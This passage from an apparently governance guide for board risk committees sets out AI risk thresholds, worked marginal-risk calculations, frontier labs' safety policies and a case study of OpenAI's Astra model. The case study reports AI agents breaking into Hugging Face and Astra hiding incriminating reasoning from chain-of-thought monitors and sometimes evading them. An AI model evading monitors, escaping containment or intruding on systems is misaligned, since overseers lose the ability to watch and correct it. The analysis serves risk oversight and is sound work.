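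Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release. Their reason is that a limit on risk addresses what the public cares about, but risk estimates are still very unreliable, much more so than tests of a model's abilities.

A *risk model* connects the two thresholds by mapping the steps from an AI model's abilities to a harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming a plan, acquiring a pathogen, growing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. The attacker has to complete all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an AI model raises the chance of completing one step from 10 to 50 percent and changes nothing else, it multiplies the chance that the whole attack succeeds by five.

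The staff can then work backward from the risk threshold to find the largest multiplier that would keep the risk within it, and identify which abilities would produce that multiplier. Koessler and colleagues found that companies already drew such maps but mostly asked whether a harm was possible, not how likely it was. This can make a capability threshold too strict as well as too loose, because a possible harm may still be very unlikely.

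Campos and colleagues turn the same idea into pairs of measurements. A *key risk indicator* is a measurement that tracks danger, usually a test score. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often people get past the filters. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a level that keeps the risk within the threshold. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a particular level of security against theft. This pairing is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent.

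The test score needs to be tied to a real-world risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large listed company by 10 percentage points. The company would then test the model on those tasks. It should also monitor outside indicators, such as criminals' growing use of AI, because these changes can make a model more dangerous even if the model itself stays the same.

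The two proposals differ in how much weight they give the numbers. Campos and colleagues treat them as binding, so they would make a company pause when its safeguards fall short. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them while the estimates are unreliable. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that is too loose by its own estimates, if it has good reason to distrust those estimates or if the capability brings substantial benefits. This exception is reasonable in principle but easy to abuse, so the committee, not management, should decide when it applies and record the reason.

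### A worked example

The grid example earlier measured money. This one counts deaths, and all its inputs are invented except the limit, which is HSE's.

Suppose 100 hostile actors a year try to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. Without help from AI, each has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 50 or more. Together they create a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. (Adding the chances is very slightly inexact, because two actors could succeed in the same year, but the error is negligible with numbers this small.)

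A company trains a model that multiplies each actor's chance by 5. This raises the total risk from 1 in 10,000 a year to 5 in 10,000, so the model adds 4 in 10,000. The company has adopted HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, or 2 in 10,000, and applies it to the risk the model adds. The added risk is twice the limit, so the company can't release the model in this form.

The staff then build filters, identity checks and monitoring that remove 75 percent of the added risk. The remaining added risk is 1 in 10,000, half the limit, so the company can release the model.

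The committee will want a rule that also works for the next model. The calculation so far is:

added risk = existing risk × (multiplier − 1) × share of the added risk that gets past the safeguards

Setting the added risk equal to the limit and solving for the multiplier gives:

largest tolerable multiplier = 1 + limit ÷ (existing risk × share that gets past the safeguards)

Without safeguards, everything gets past, so the largest tolerable multiplier is 1 + 2 ÷ 1 = 3. With safeguards that stop 75 percent, it is 1 + 2 ÷ 0.25 = 9.

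If four companies with similar models share the limit equally, each may add only 0.5 in 10,000. Even with the safeguards, the largest allowed multiplier is then 1 + 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 3, so sharing the limit cancels the entire gain from the safeguards. The model with a multiplier of 5, which passed comfortably before, now fails because it adds 1 in 10,000.

| Multiplier | Added risk per 10,000 years, no safeguards | Added risk with 75% removed | Within the full limit of 2? | Within a quarter share of 0.5? |
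|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes, even without safeguards | Only with safeguards |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Only with safeguards | No |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | Only with safeguards | No |
| 20 | 19 | 4.75 | No | No |

In the last row, a more capable model with a multiplier of 20 adds 19 in 10,000 without safeguards and 4.75 with them, more than twice the full limit. The safeguards remove the same share of the added risk as before, but the added risk is much larger. To release this model, the company would need safeguards that remove about 90 percent of the added risk under the full limit, or more than 97 percent under a quarter share. A committee therefore can't assume that safeguards it approved for one model will be enough for its successor.

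The multiplier also has to include every way the model changes the risk. Anterola and colleagues distinguish three ways. A model can lead to more attempts, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or make a successful attack worse. Suppose the model with a multiplier of 5 also leads another 100 actors to attempt an attack. The total risk before safeguards is then 10 in 10,000, and the added risk is 9 in 10,000. After safeguards, 2.25 in 10,000 remains, which is over the limit, but staff who tested only how much the model helps one skilled attacker would have approved it.

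The result also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues give each form of release a factor relative to ordinary public access through the company's servers. The factor is below 1 for access limited to a few trusted customers and can be above 1 for published weights, since anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. In the example, publishing the weights would make the filters and identity checks useless, and the largest tolerable multiplier would drop from 9 to 3 even if nothing else changed.

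### The warning level and what follows

Suppose the company accepts a quarter share, so its largest tolerable multiplier is 3. It should act before a test shows a multiplier of 3, because models improve during training, users find better ways to prompt them, and a test may miss some of what a model can do. If staff test every three months and believe the multiplier could grow by half in that time, the warning level should be 2, because 2 × 1.5 is 3. If they test less often, or trust the test less, the warning level should be lower. Campos and colleagues want tests designed to find the upper bound of what a model can do, repeated both at fixed intervals and whenever training has used a certain amount of additional computing power.

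The company should write down in advance what it will do at each level. When a model reaches the warning level, staff tell the committee's chair, test more often and start building the safeguards that the next level requires. When it reaches the capability threshold, the company needs the committee's approval to continue, and it must also stop training if the safeguards are too weak. Koessler and colleagues list other possible consequences, including another round of tests with outside evaluators and a requirement to notify a regulator. These are useful additions but poor substitutes for a halt, because a company can notify a regulator and still release the model.

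Companies can do most of this work before the final training run. Campos and colleagues advise them to set the thresholds and predict which ones a new model will cross while they are still planning the model. Strong protection against theft can take a long time to build, and people who work on safeguards in the last weeks before a launch are under pressure to decide that the existing ones are good enough.

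### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The most serious objection to this approach is that nobody knows the inputs, which Koessler and colleagues accept is the main limitation of risk thresholds. No one has counted the hostile actors, and a one-in-a-million chance can't be observed directly. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

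The uncertainty greatly affects the result. If each actor's unaided chance is 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than in the example, the largest tolerable multiplier with safeguards falls from 9 to 1.8. If it is 1 in 10 million, the multiplier rises to 81. At the higher chance, the company could hardly release any model that helps attackers, while at the lower one it could release almost anything. A committee cannot tell from the calculation which figure is right.

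Anterola and colleagues had the same difficulty. They planned to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support one. They did produce estimates for cyberattacks, but they describe their inputs as illustrative. Even the damage that cyberattacks already cause is hard to establish. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

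The usual reply is that a capability threshold still depends on an estimate of risk. Suppose a committee doesn't estimate probabilities and decides that a model with a multiplier of up to 9 is acceptable if the safeguards stop 75 percent of the added risk. If the existing risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, this rule keeps the added risk within HSE's limit. If the existing risk is 1 in 1,000, the same rule permits ten times the limit. The committee has either assumed that the existing risk is low or accepted a much larger danger, and no one could tell which from the minutes. A threshold worded as "meaningful uplift" depends on the same assumption but makes it even harder to find.

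This reply is right that some estimate is unavoidable and that a written one is easier to challenge, but the written estimate may still be poor. Directors may also trust a number like 1.0 in 10,000 more than they should, and executives who need a result below 2 in 10,000 have a motive to find one. Koessler and colleagues worry about this incentive. One of their remedies is to have a different expert estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the total to get the result the company wants.

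Other industries don't rely on risk calculations for everything. HSE expects companies to begin with established good practice, whatever the estimated risk, and reports that this is enough to control the risk in most cases. For example, a machine needs a guard even if someone calculates that an accident is unlikely. An AI company could likewise adopt the strongest safeguards known to work, without estimating the risk. But good practice comes from experience, and HSE notes that it may not exist for new or poorly studied hazards. There isn't yet much agreed practice for a model that can help design a pathogen, so the company has to reason about the risk directly.

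The committee should use the estimates but rely on them cautiously. The staff should give it a range and show whether the decision changes within it. In the example, if the existing risk could be ten times lower or ten times higher than 1 in 10,000, a model with a multiplier of 5 and safeguards that remove 75 percent of the added risk adds between 0.1 and 10 in 10,000 a year. The limit of 2 in 10,000 lies inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether the model meets it. For a harm this serious and irreversible, the committee should plan for the high end rather than choose the middle figure because it permits the launch. Planning for the high end would require safeguards that remove 95 percent of the added risk. If the company can't achieve that, it can limit access to the model or pay for research that narrows the range.

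### Total risk or added risk

A company has to say whether its risk limit covers all the risk from terrorists and criminals or only the risk its model adds, called the **marginal risk**. The two differ because terrorists and criminals exist with or without AI. For a chemical plant, the total risk and the added risk are the same, because without the plant there would be no risk of an explosion.

The example above used marginal risk. If the limit of 2 in 10,000 applied to total risk instead, the existing risk would account for half of it, and the largest tolerable multiplier with safeguards would be 5 rather than 9. If the number of terrorists then doubled for reasons unrelated to AI, the existing risk alone would equal the limit. The company would have to withdraw every model that helped them even slightly, and total risk would still be at the limit.

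Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They say the company should express it as an absolute amount, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks. For a new kind of danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the existing risk is close to zero, so marginal and total risk are about the same.

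Marginal risk depends on a baseline, and companies choose different ones. As Ziosi and colleagues note, some compare a new model with what people can do. Others compare it with AI systems that are already available, which allows the risk to grow without any model breaking the rule. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000, and a company releases five models, comparing each with the one before. If each adds 1.9 in 10,000, just under the limit, the committee approves all five and the yearly risk rises to 10.5 in 10,000. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this way of measuring can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

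A fixed baseline prevents this, but the Forum fairly objects that if a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back its own gives up the benefits and may protect nobody. Yet every company can make that argument, and Koessler and colleagues describe how each then behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The argument also assumes that the rival's model is as capable, as easy to get and as poorly guarded as the company claims, which an executive who wants to launch has no reason to check.

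A committee can ask for two risk figures. The first would compare the model with a world without advanced AI, using a baseline that the company fixes on a stated date. The second would compare it with what attackers can already get today. The risk threshold should apply to the first figure and cover all of the company's models together. If management wants to exceed the threshold because a rival has made the danger unavoidable, the full board should decide, with evidence that the rival's model is equivalent, so that exceptions remain possible but rare.

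### Who can accept a risk for the public

Campos et al. and Koessler et al. agree that regulators should ideally set these limits. A company that sets its own limits receives the profits, while outsiders, many of whom have never used its products, bear most of the danger. HSE's rules for individual risk reflect a similar concern. They set the highest tolerable yearly chance of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers in dangerous industries and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk.

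Elected politicians have some claim to accept a risk on the public's behalf, and they can lose their seats over it. Ministers accepted the risk at Canvey Island after Parliament had discussed the reports. Directors of an AI company have no comparable authority, however careful they are. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits requires public discussion. Having a national regulator decide would be a great improvement on a company deciding alone, but it would not fully solve the problem, because a model sold from California can contribute to deaths in Lagos or Jakarta.

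Until a regulator acts, though, someone at the company accepts a risk every time it releases a model. If the threshold is undefined, executives decide how much risk to accept through the safeguards they choose, without stating it. The committee should therefore set a provisional limit. Management can supply the analysis but shouldn't choose the number, because management will later have to meet it. The full board should formally adopt the limit, so that it has to explain itself if it later overrules the committee.

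Campos and colleagues advise companies to consult the public first and to justify any large departure from the limits that other industries use. The consultation should present the actual proposal, including the number of deaths, their probability, the models involved and the expected benefits. Asking only whether people want AI to be safe would be of little use. When British officials faced objections to similar openness about nuclear power, some experts argued that the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and that discussing them would only provoke opposition. HSE replied that many people were already worried and ought to have an accurate account of the risks. An AI company should publish its limit and the range of its estimates for the same reason. Some readers will find 1 in 5,000 a year shockingly high, and the company should hear from them before the release.

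## How AI companies' thresholds have worked in practice

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies publish their capability thresholds in safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what these policies have in common, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for updating the policy. None of the four companies named here has published the probability of a disaster that it would tolerate. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company did what it promised to do at a threshold, but not whether the threshold is in the right place.

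### What each company measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In biology, a model is High if it enables a novice to make a known weapon. It is Critical if it enables an expert to make a dangerous new one, or if it does all the laboratory work itself through connected equipment.

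A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The chief executive or his designee makes the final decision, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and can act without their advice. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so he can change a threshold that one of the company's models is about to cross, unless the board reverses him.

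Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can help a stronger group, such as a moderately well-funded team with expert members, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Earlier versions required Anthropic to have a fixed package of safeguards ready at each level. The third version distinguishes between safeguards Anthropic plans to use whatever its rivals do and stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry.

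Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for hacking if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to a limit on risk than OpenAI's. Google also sets an alert level below each threshold, similar to the warning level described earlier. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for hacking but not the critical level.

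In February 2025, Meta began by listing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as an attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network without human help, and worked out the steps leading to each. It then asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to complete those steps.

The table gives each company's most serious level for one kind of harm.

| Company and version | What the model can do | What follows | Who decides |
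|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical: attack many well-protected systems without human help | Halt development until the company has specified good enough safeguards | Chief executive or his designee; the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | CB-2: help a capable team make new weapons worse than COVID-19 | Explain the risk and safeguards in a published report; the stricter safeguards are recommendations to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves changes to the policy |
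| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Add severe expected harm through hacking | Prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before release | A corporate governance body, which need not be a board committee |
| Meta, February 2025 | Uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent with safeguards | Stop development | Senior executives |

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds, and a company can loosen them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

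The law's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on more than its figures of 50 people killed or injured and $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack in which a criminal gang uses a model but directs every step may therefore fall outside the definition.

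The EU's code of practice is more demanding. For each major risk, a signatory must define its own measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. It must also choose and explain a test for whether the risks are acceptable, include a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risks pass.

OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar much higher, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet the top cybersecurity tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is word for word the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI had worked backward from a tolerable amount of harm,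 as the previous section recommends, the stricter definition should have produced a lower capability threshold.

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold appears only in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company has named a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53, and that one commits it only to withholding a model from release while the risk exceeds acceptable levels. A risk committee should find out which of its company's promises are legally enforceable, because executives under pressure will probably give up the others first.

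### How Astra became Critical

The best-documented case of a company reaching its own risk threshold is OpenAI's in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated this way. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it also could not rule out capabilities at the next level, Critical, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It isolated the places where staff tested Astra, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* points out that the Critical threshold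 had been theoretical until then.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared its Astra model Critical on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built a web page that could run commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened the page.

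OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers.

The threshold changed how OpenAI acted. After August 7, the company monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. But OpenAI took many of its other precautions, including a two-week pause in some training, because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it would probably have taken those precautions without any threshold.

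It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The *Preparedness Framework* describes in detail the safeguards that a High model needs, but has no equivalent description for a Critical model. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a revision on August 18. Sixteen days later it released Astra under the old text, and it does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

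OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the model's safeguards. *Path to Astra* lists two aims for them, which are to prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected systems and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. A standard would also include a figure to compare with the test results. On a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not say what score would have been too low. Filters outside the model may stop many of the remaining attempts, but OpenAI gave no required figure for those either.

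Stein-Perlman had pointed out this gap more than a year earlier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He approved of the clearer structure and the new attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But he thought the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed that one safeguard had become weaker. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to. OpenAI went ahead with the release partly because Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol in other tests. The framework sets no minimum for how easy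 a model must be to monitor, so no one had to ask the board for an exception.

### What the board committee did

The public record shows almost nothing about the board committee's role. OpenAI's posts about Astra on August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3 do not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports but does not require its approval, even for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says the committee "may" oversee the company's decisions about models, which doesn't establish whether it oversaw the decisions about Astra.

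The committee may have been very active in the 27 days between the first warning and the release, which was enough time for several meetings and a long list of questions. OpenAI could clear this up in one sentence by giving the date the committee reviewed Astra and any conditions it attached. The approval rule recommended earlier would have required the committee to vote before the release.

The committee also has a limited role in changing the rules. Executives present important updates of the *Frontier Governance Framework* to the committee "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say that the committee must approve them. For EU purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risk. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so these directors are in a weak position to oppose it.

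### The model OpenAI held back

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developers conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for the models it ships.

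OpenAI has not published how high that bar is. Its capability thresholds could not have settled the matter, because the previous Astra had already reached Critical, the highest level. The framework offers several ways to argue that a dangerous model is safe enough, but it sets no pass mark. One way is to show that the model consistently follows its instructions, and lying to users or trying to escape a container would count as evidence against that.

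By September OpenAI had added stricter checks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and a period of restricted use before most staff get access. OpenAI may have internal criteria for passing. On the public evidence, the written rules gave OpenAI grounds to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back but did not require it to, so whoever made the decision seems to have relied on their own judgment.

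OpenAI's judgment was cautious and probably cost the company money. It shows that a company can act responsibly without a precise threshold. But the lack of a precise threshold would also have allowed OpenAI to release the model if a rival had been about to launch something better. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which will help a committee only if it knows beforehand what result would make one fail.

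The shelving also exposes a gap that other companies will run into. Once a model reaches a framework's top tier, its successors have no further capability threshold to cross, however much more dangerous they are. The EU code requires a tier that the model has not reached. Astra fits the description of OpenAI's highest cybersecurity tier, so OpenAI seems to need a fourth tier.

### When tests can't rule it out

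Before OpenAI did so with GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic had treated a model as crossing a risk threshold without proof that it had. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 its stricter ASL-3 protections, which are misuse filters and defenses against theft, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI describes this precautionary approach as its practice in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

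Caution in applying thresholds is sensible. A test shows what a model did on one occasion with one set of tools, and OpenAI's policy is to treat such results as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. People may die if the company wrongly decides that a model is safe, whereas wrongly deciding that it is dangerous means some customers get unnecessary refusals.

However, the practice is much less burdensome for a company at some levels than at others. When OpenAI couldn't rule out High, it had to apply safeguards that it had mostly built already. When it couldn't rule out Critical, treating Astra as Critical would have meant halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. The company instead applied stricter security and continued the work that met the new requirements. For the 25 days until September 1, Astra was in a category that the framework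 doesn't define.

Applying the "High" label as a precaution also makes it less informative. It may mean that experts watched the model carry out an attack, or that the tests had become too easy to be useful. A director needs to know which, because the second is a reason to pay for better tests.

A committee can deal with both problems by having staff report one of three results: ruled out, not ruled out, or demonstrated. The company should decide in advance what each result leads to and set a deadline for resolving a "not ruled out" result. If the deadline passes without an answer, the model is treated as having crossed the threshold, with all the consequences, including a halt.

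### Changing a threshold as it comes near

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version of its policy dropped that promise. Anthropic would now delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe serious.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The tests had proved ambiguous, so a model could stay near a threshold for a long time without anyone knowing whether it had crossed it. Governments had been slow to regulate. A single company probably could not achieve the strongest security against theft. And if one careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone.

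Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told the magazine that he saw the change as a sign that methods for controlling risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without a fixed threshold that triggers a halt, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause are serious, but most were foreseeable in 2023, when it already had competitors and nobody knew how to test for these dangers reliably. Such a promise is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached. It had made a smaller change of this kind eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights.

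OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its 2025 revision removed the two lowest of four levels because, according to the change log, they played no part in its safety work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the lower levels had helped people think about how close a model was to danger. The revision announced in August 2026 looks stricter, at least in outline. OpenAI said it would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and it had already tightened several requirements. It was responding partly to its own mistake. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do.

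Companies need to be able to change their thresholds, because some will turn out to be set at the wrong level and people will eventually ignore a rule that no one can correct. But a committee can let management tighten a threshold immediately and require the full board's approval to loosen one. A looser threshold should apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, so that nobody can loosen a threshold to get a current model released. If the company announces that its framework is out of date, the committee should ask for the new version before approving a model that the old one covers poorly.

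### Exceptions for what competitors do

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in any of its posts on Astra.

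The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether it happened. Having stronger safeguards than the other company means little if that company has almost none. The judgment about overall risk is the most open to wishful thinking, and the framework leaves it to the same executives who want to release the model.

Google DeepMind's exception is vaguer. The company has written that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Meta's exception is part of the threshold. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables it and so may never count as critical, and nobody at Meta would have to request or explain an exception.

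OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a High model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays the same whatever rivals release. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. Competitors' models can therefore still lead the group to accept weaker safeguards, and a committee would find this harder to notice than a change in the threshold.

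Shared limits would remove much of the need for such exceptions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published in Greek on December 1, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that companies agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level. At the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which had become harder with Astra.

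The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It would also measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A committee therefore could not yet rely on such scores to establish that a rival had crossed a limit.

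## Checking that the assessment covers every serious risk

A capability threshold protects people only from dangers that somebody at the company has thought of. If the staff have never considered a way a model could cause harm, they have no test for it, and the committee's papers don't mention it. Directors are unlikely to find a missing risk on their own, but they can check how the staff looked for risks, ask which ones they left out and why, and pay someone else to look again.

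### The risk register

The check usually starts with a risk register, a list of the risks the company has identified. Each entry typically gives the likelihood and severity of the harm, the safeguards against it, the person responsible and the date of the last review. In the grid example, one entry would cover criminals using the public model to attack an electricity grid. It would give a residual risk of 0.2 percent a year and name the research lead as the person responsible.

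A register is good for keeping track of known risks. Directors can see at once that an entry has no owner or that nobody has reviewed it for a year. But the register doesn't show them which risks are missing, and a long register makes this worse, because 200 entries look thorough even if none of them covers the theft of model weights. Registers also list risks one at a time, so they can miss risks that arise in combination. A weak password on a test server may be a minor risk, and testing a model's hacking skills may be an acceptable one, but testing the model on that server could create a serious and unacceptable risk.

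The committee should ask for a list of the risks that staff considered and left out. Campos and colleagues recommend starting from published catalogs of AI risks. They would let a company exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they want the company to record its justification. Scientists agree on so little about frontier AI that few exclusions would pass this test, but a written justification lets a director check later whether it still holds. For example, a company might exclude a risk because nobody outside the company can use the model, and that reason would no longer hold once an outside tester gets access.

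### Ways to find what is missing

In a scenario exercise, senior managers spend a few hours working through an invented crisis. Suppose a foreign bank calls on a Friday evening to report that one of the company's models is inside the bank's network. The managers have to decide who can shut the model down, who talks to the bank, and when to tell the directors. The exercise is a quick way to find gaps in responsibility. Managers learn much less about the technology, and they practice only for the dangers that the scenario's author imagined. Someone from outside management should write the scenario, and the committee's chair should watch the exercise.

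Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a harm and works backward. For example, to run the company's model without filters, a thief needs both the weights and enough computing power. To get the weights, he can break in, bribe an employee or buy them from another thief. An event tree works forward from a single event, such as a stolen password, and branches on whether an alarm goes off, whether anyone responds, and whether they respond in time.

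Using the trees together is a good way to find a single failure that defeats several safeguards, such as a stolen password that also lets the thief turn off the alarm. The trees work best when engineers know a system's parts and the ways each one can fail, as they do with a pump. An AI model may do something that nobody put on the tree. The trees can also miss accidents in which every part works as its designers intended.

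Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to find accidents that can happen without any part breaking. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999, when its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines.

An STPA analyst begins with the losses the organization wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what, including the commands each controller gives and the information it gets back. For each command, she asks what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Then she asks why a sensible controller might do any of these things.

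In a test of a model's hacking ability, for example, the controller is the employee on call, the command is to stop the test, and the information comes from security alerts. It is dangerous if the model gets out of its test environment and the employee doesn't stop the test. He might not know what the model is supposed to be doing, or think that only the research lead can stop the test. The analyst can find this problem without guessing *how* the model gets out, which makes the method well suited to AI. But the method is slow, depends on an accurate diagram, and produces a long list of problems without probabilities, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

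Red teaming means having people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses. In open-ended red teaming, they can also look for risks that aren't on the company's list. Campos and colleagues want both employees and outsiders to do this, and they want companies to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. Staff may have checked only what the model learned about biology in training, but a user can now supply the missing knowledge in a document.

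Open-ended red teaming finds unexpected behavior in the actual model, but it can easily miss behavior that takes weeks to develop or appears only when many copies run at once. The findings also have to reach the people who keep the risk register. METR's sample safety framework for AI developers has a separate heading for this step.

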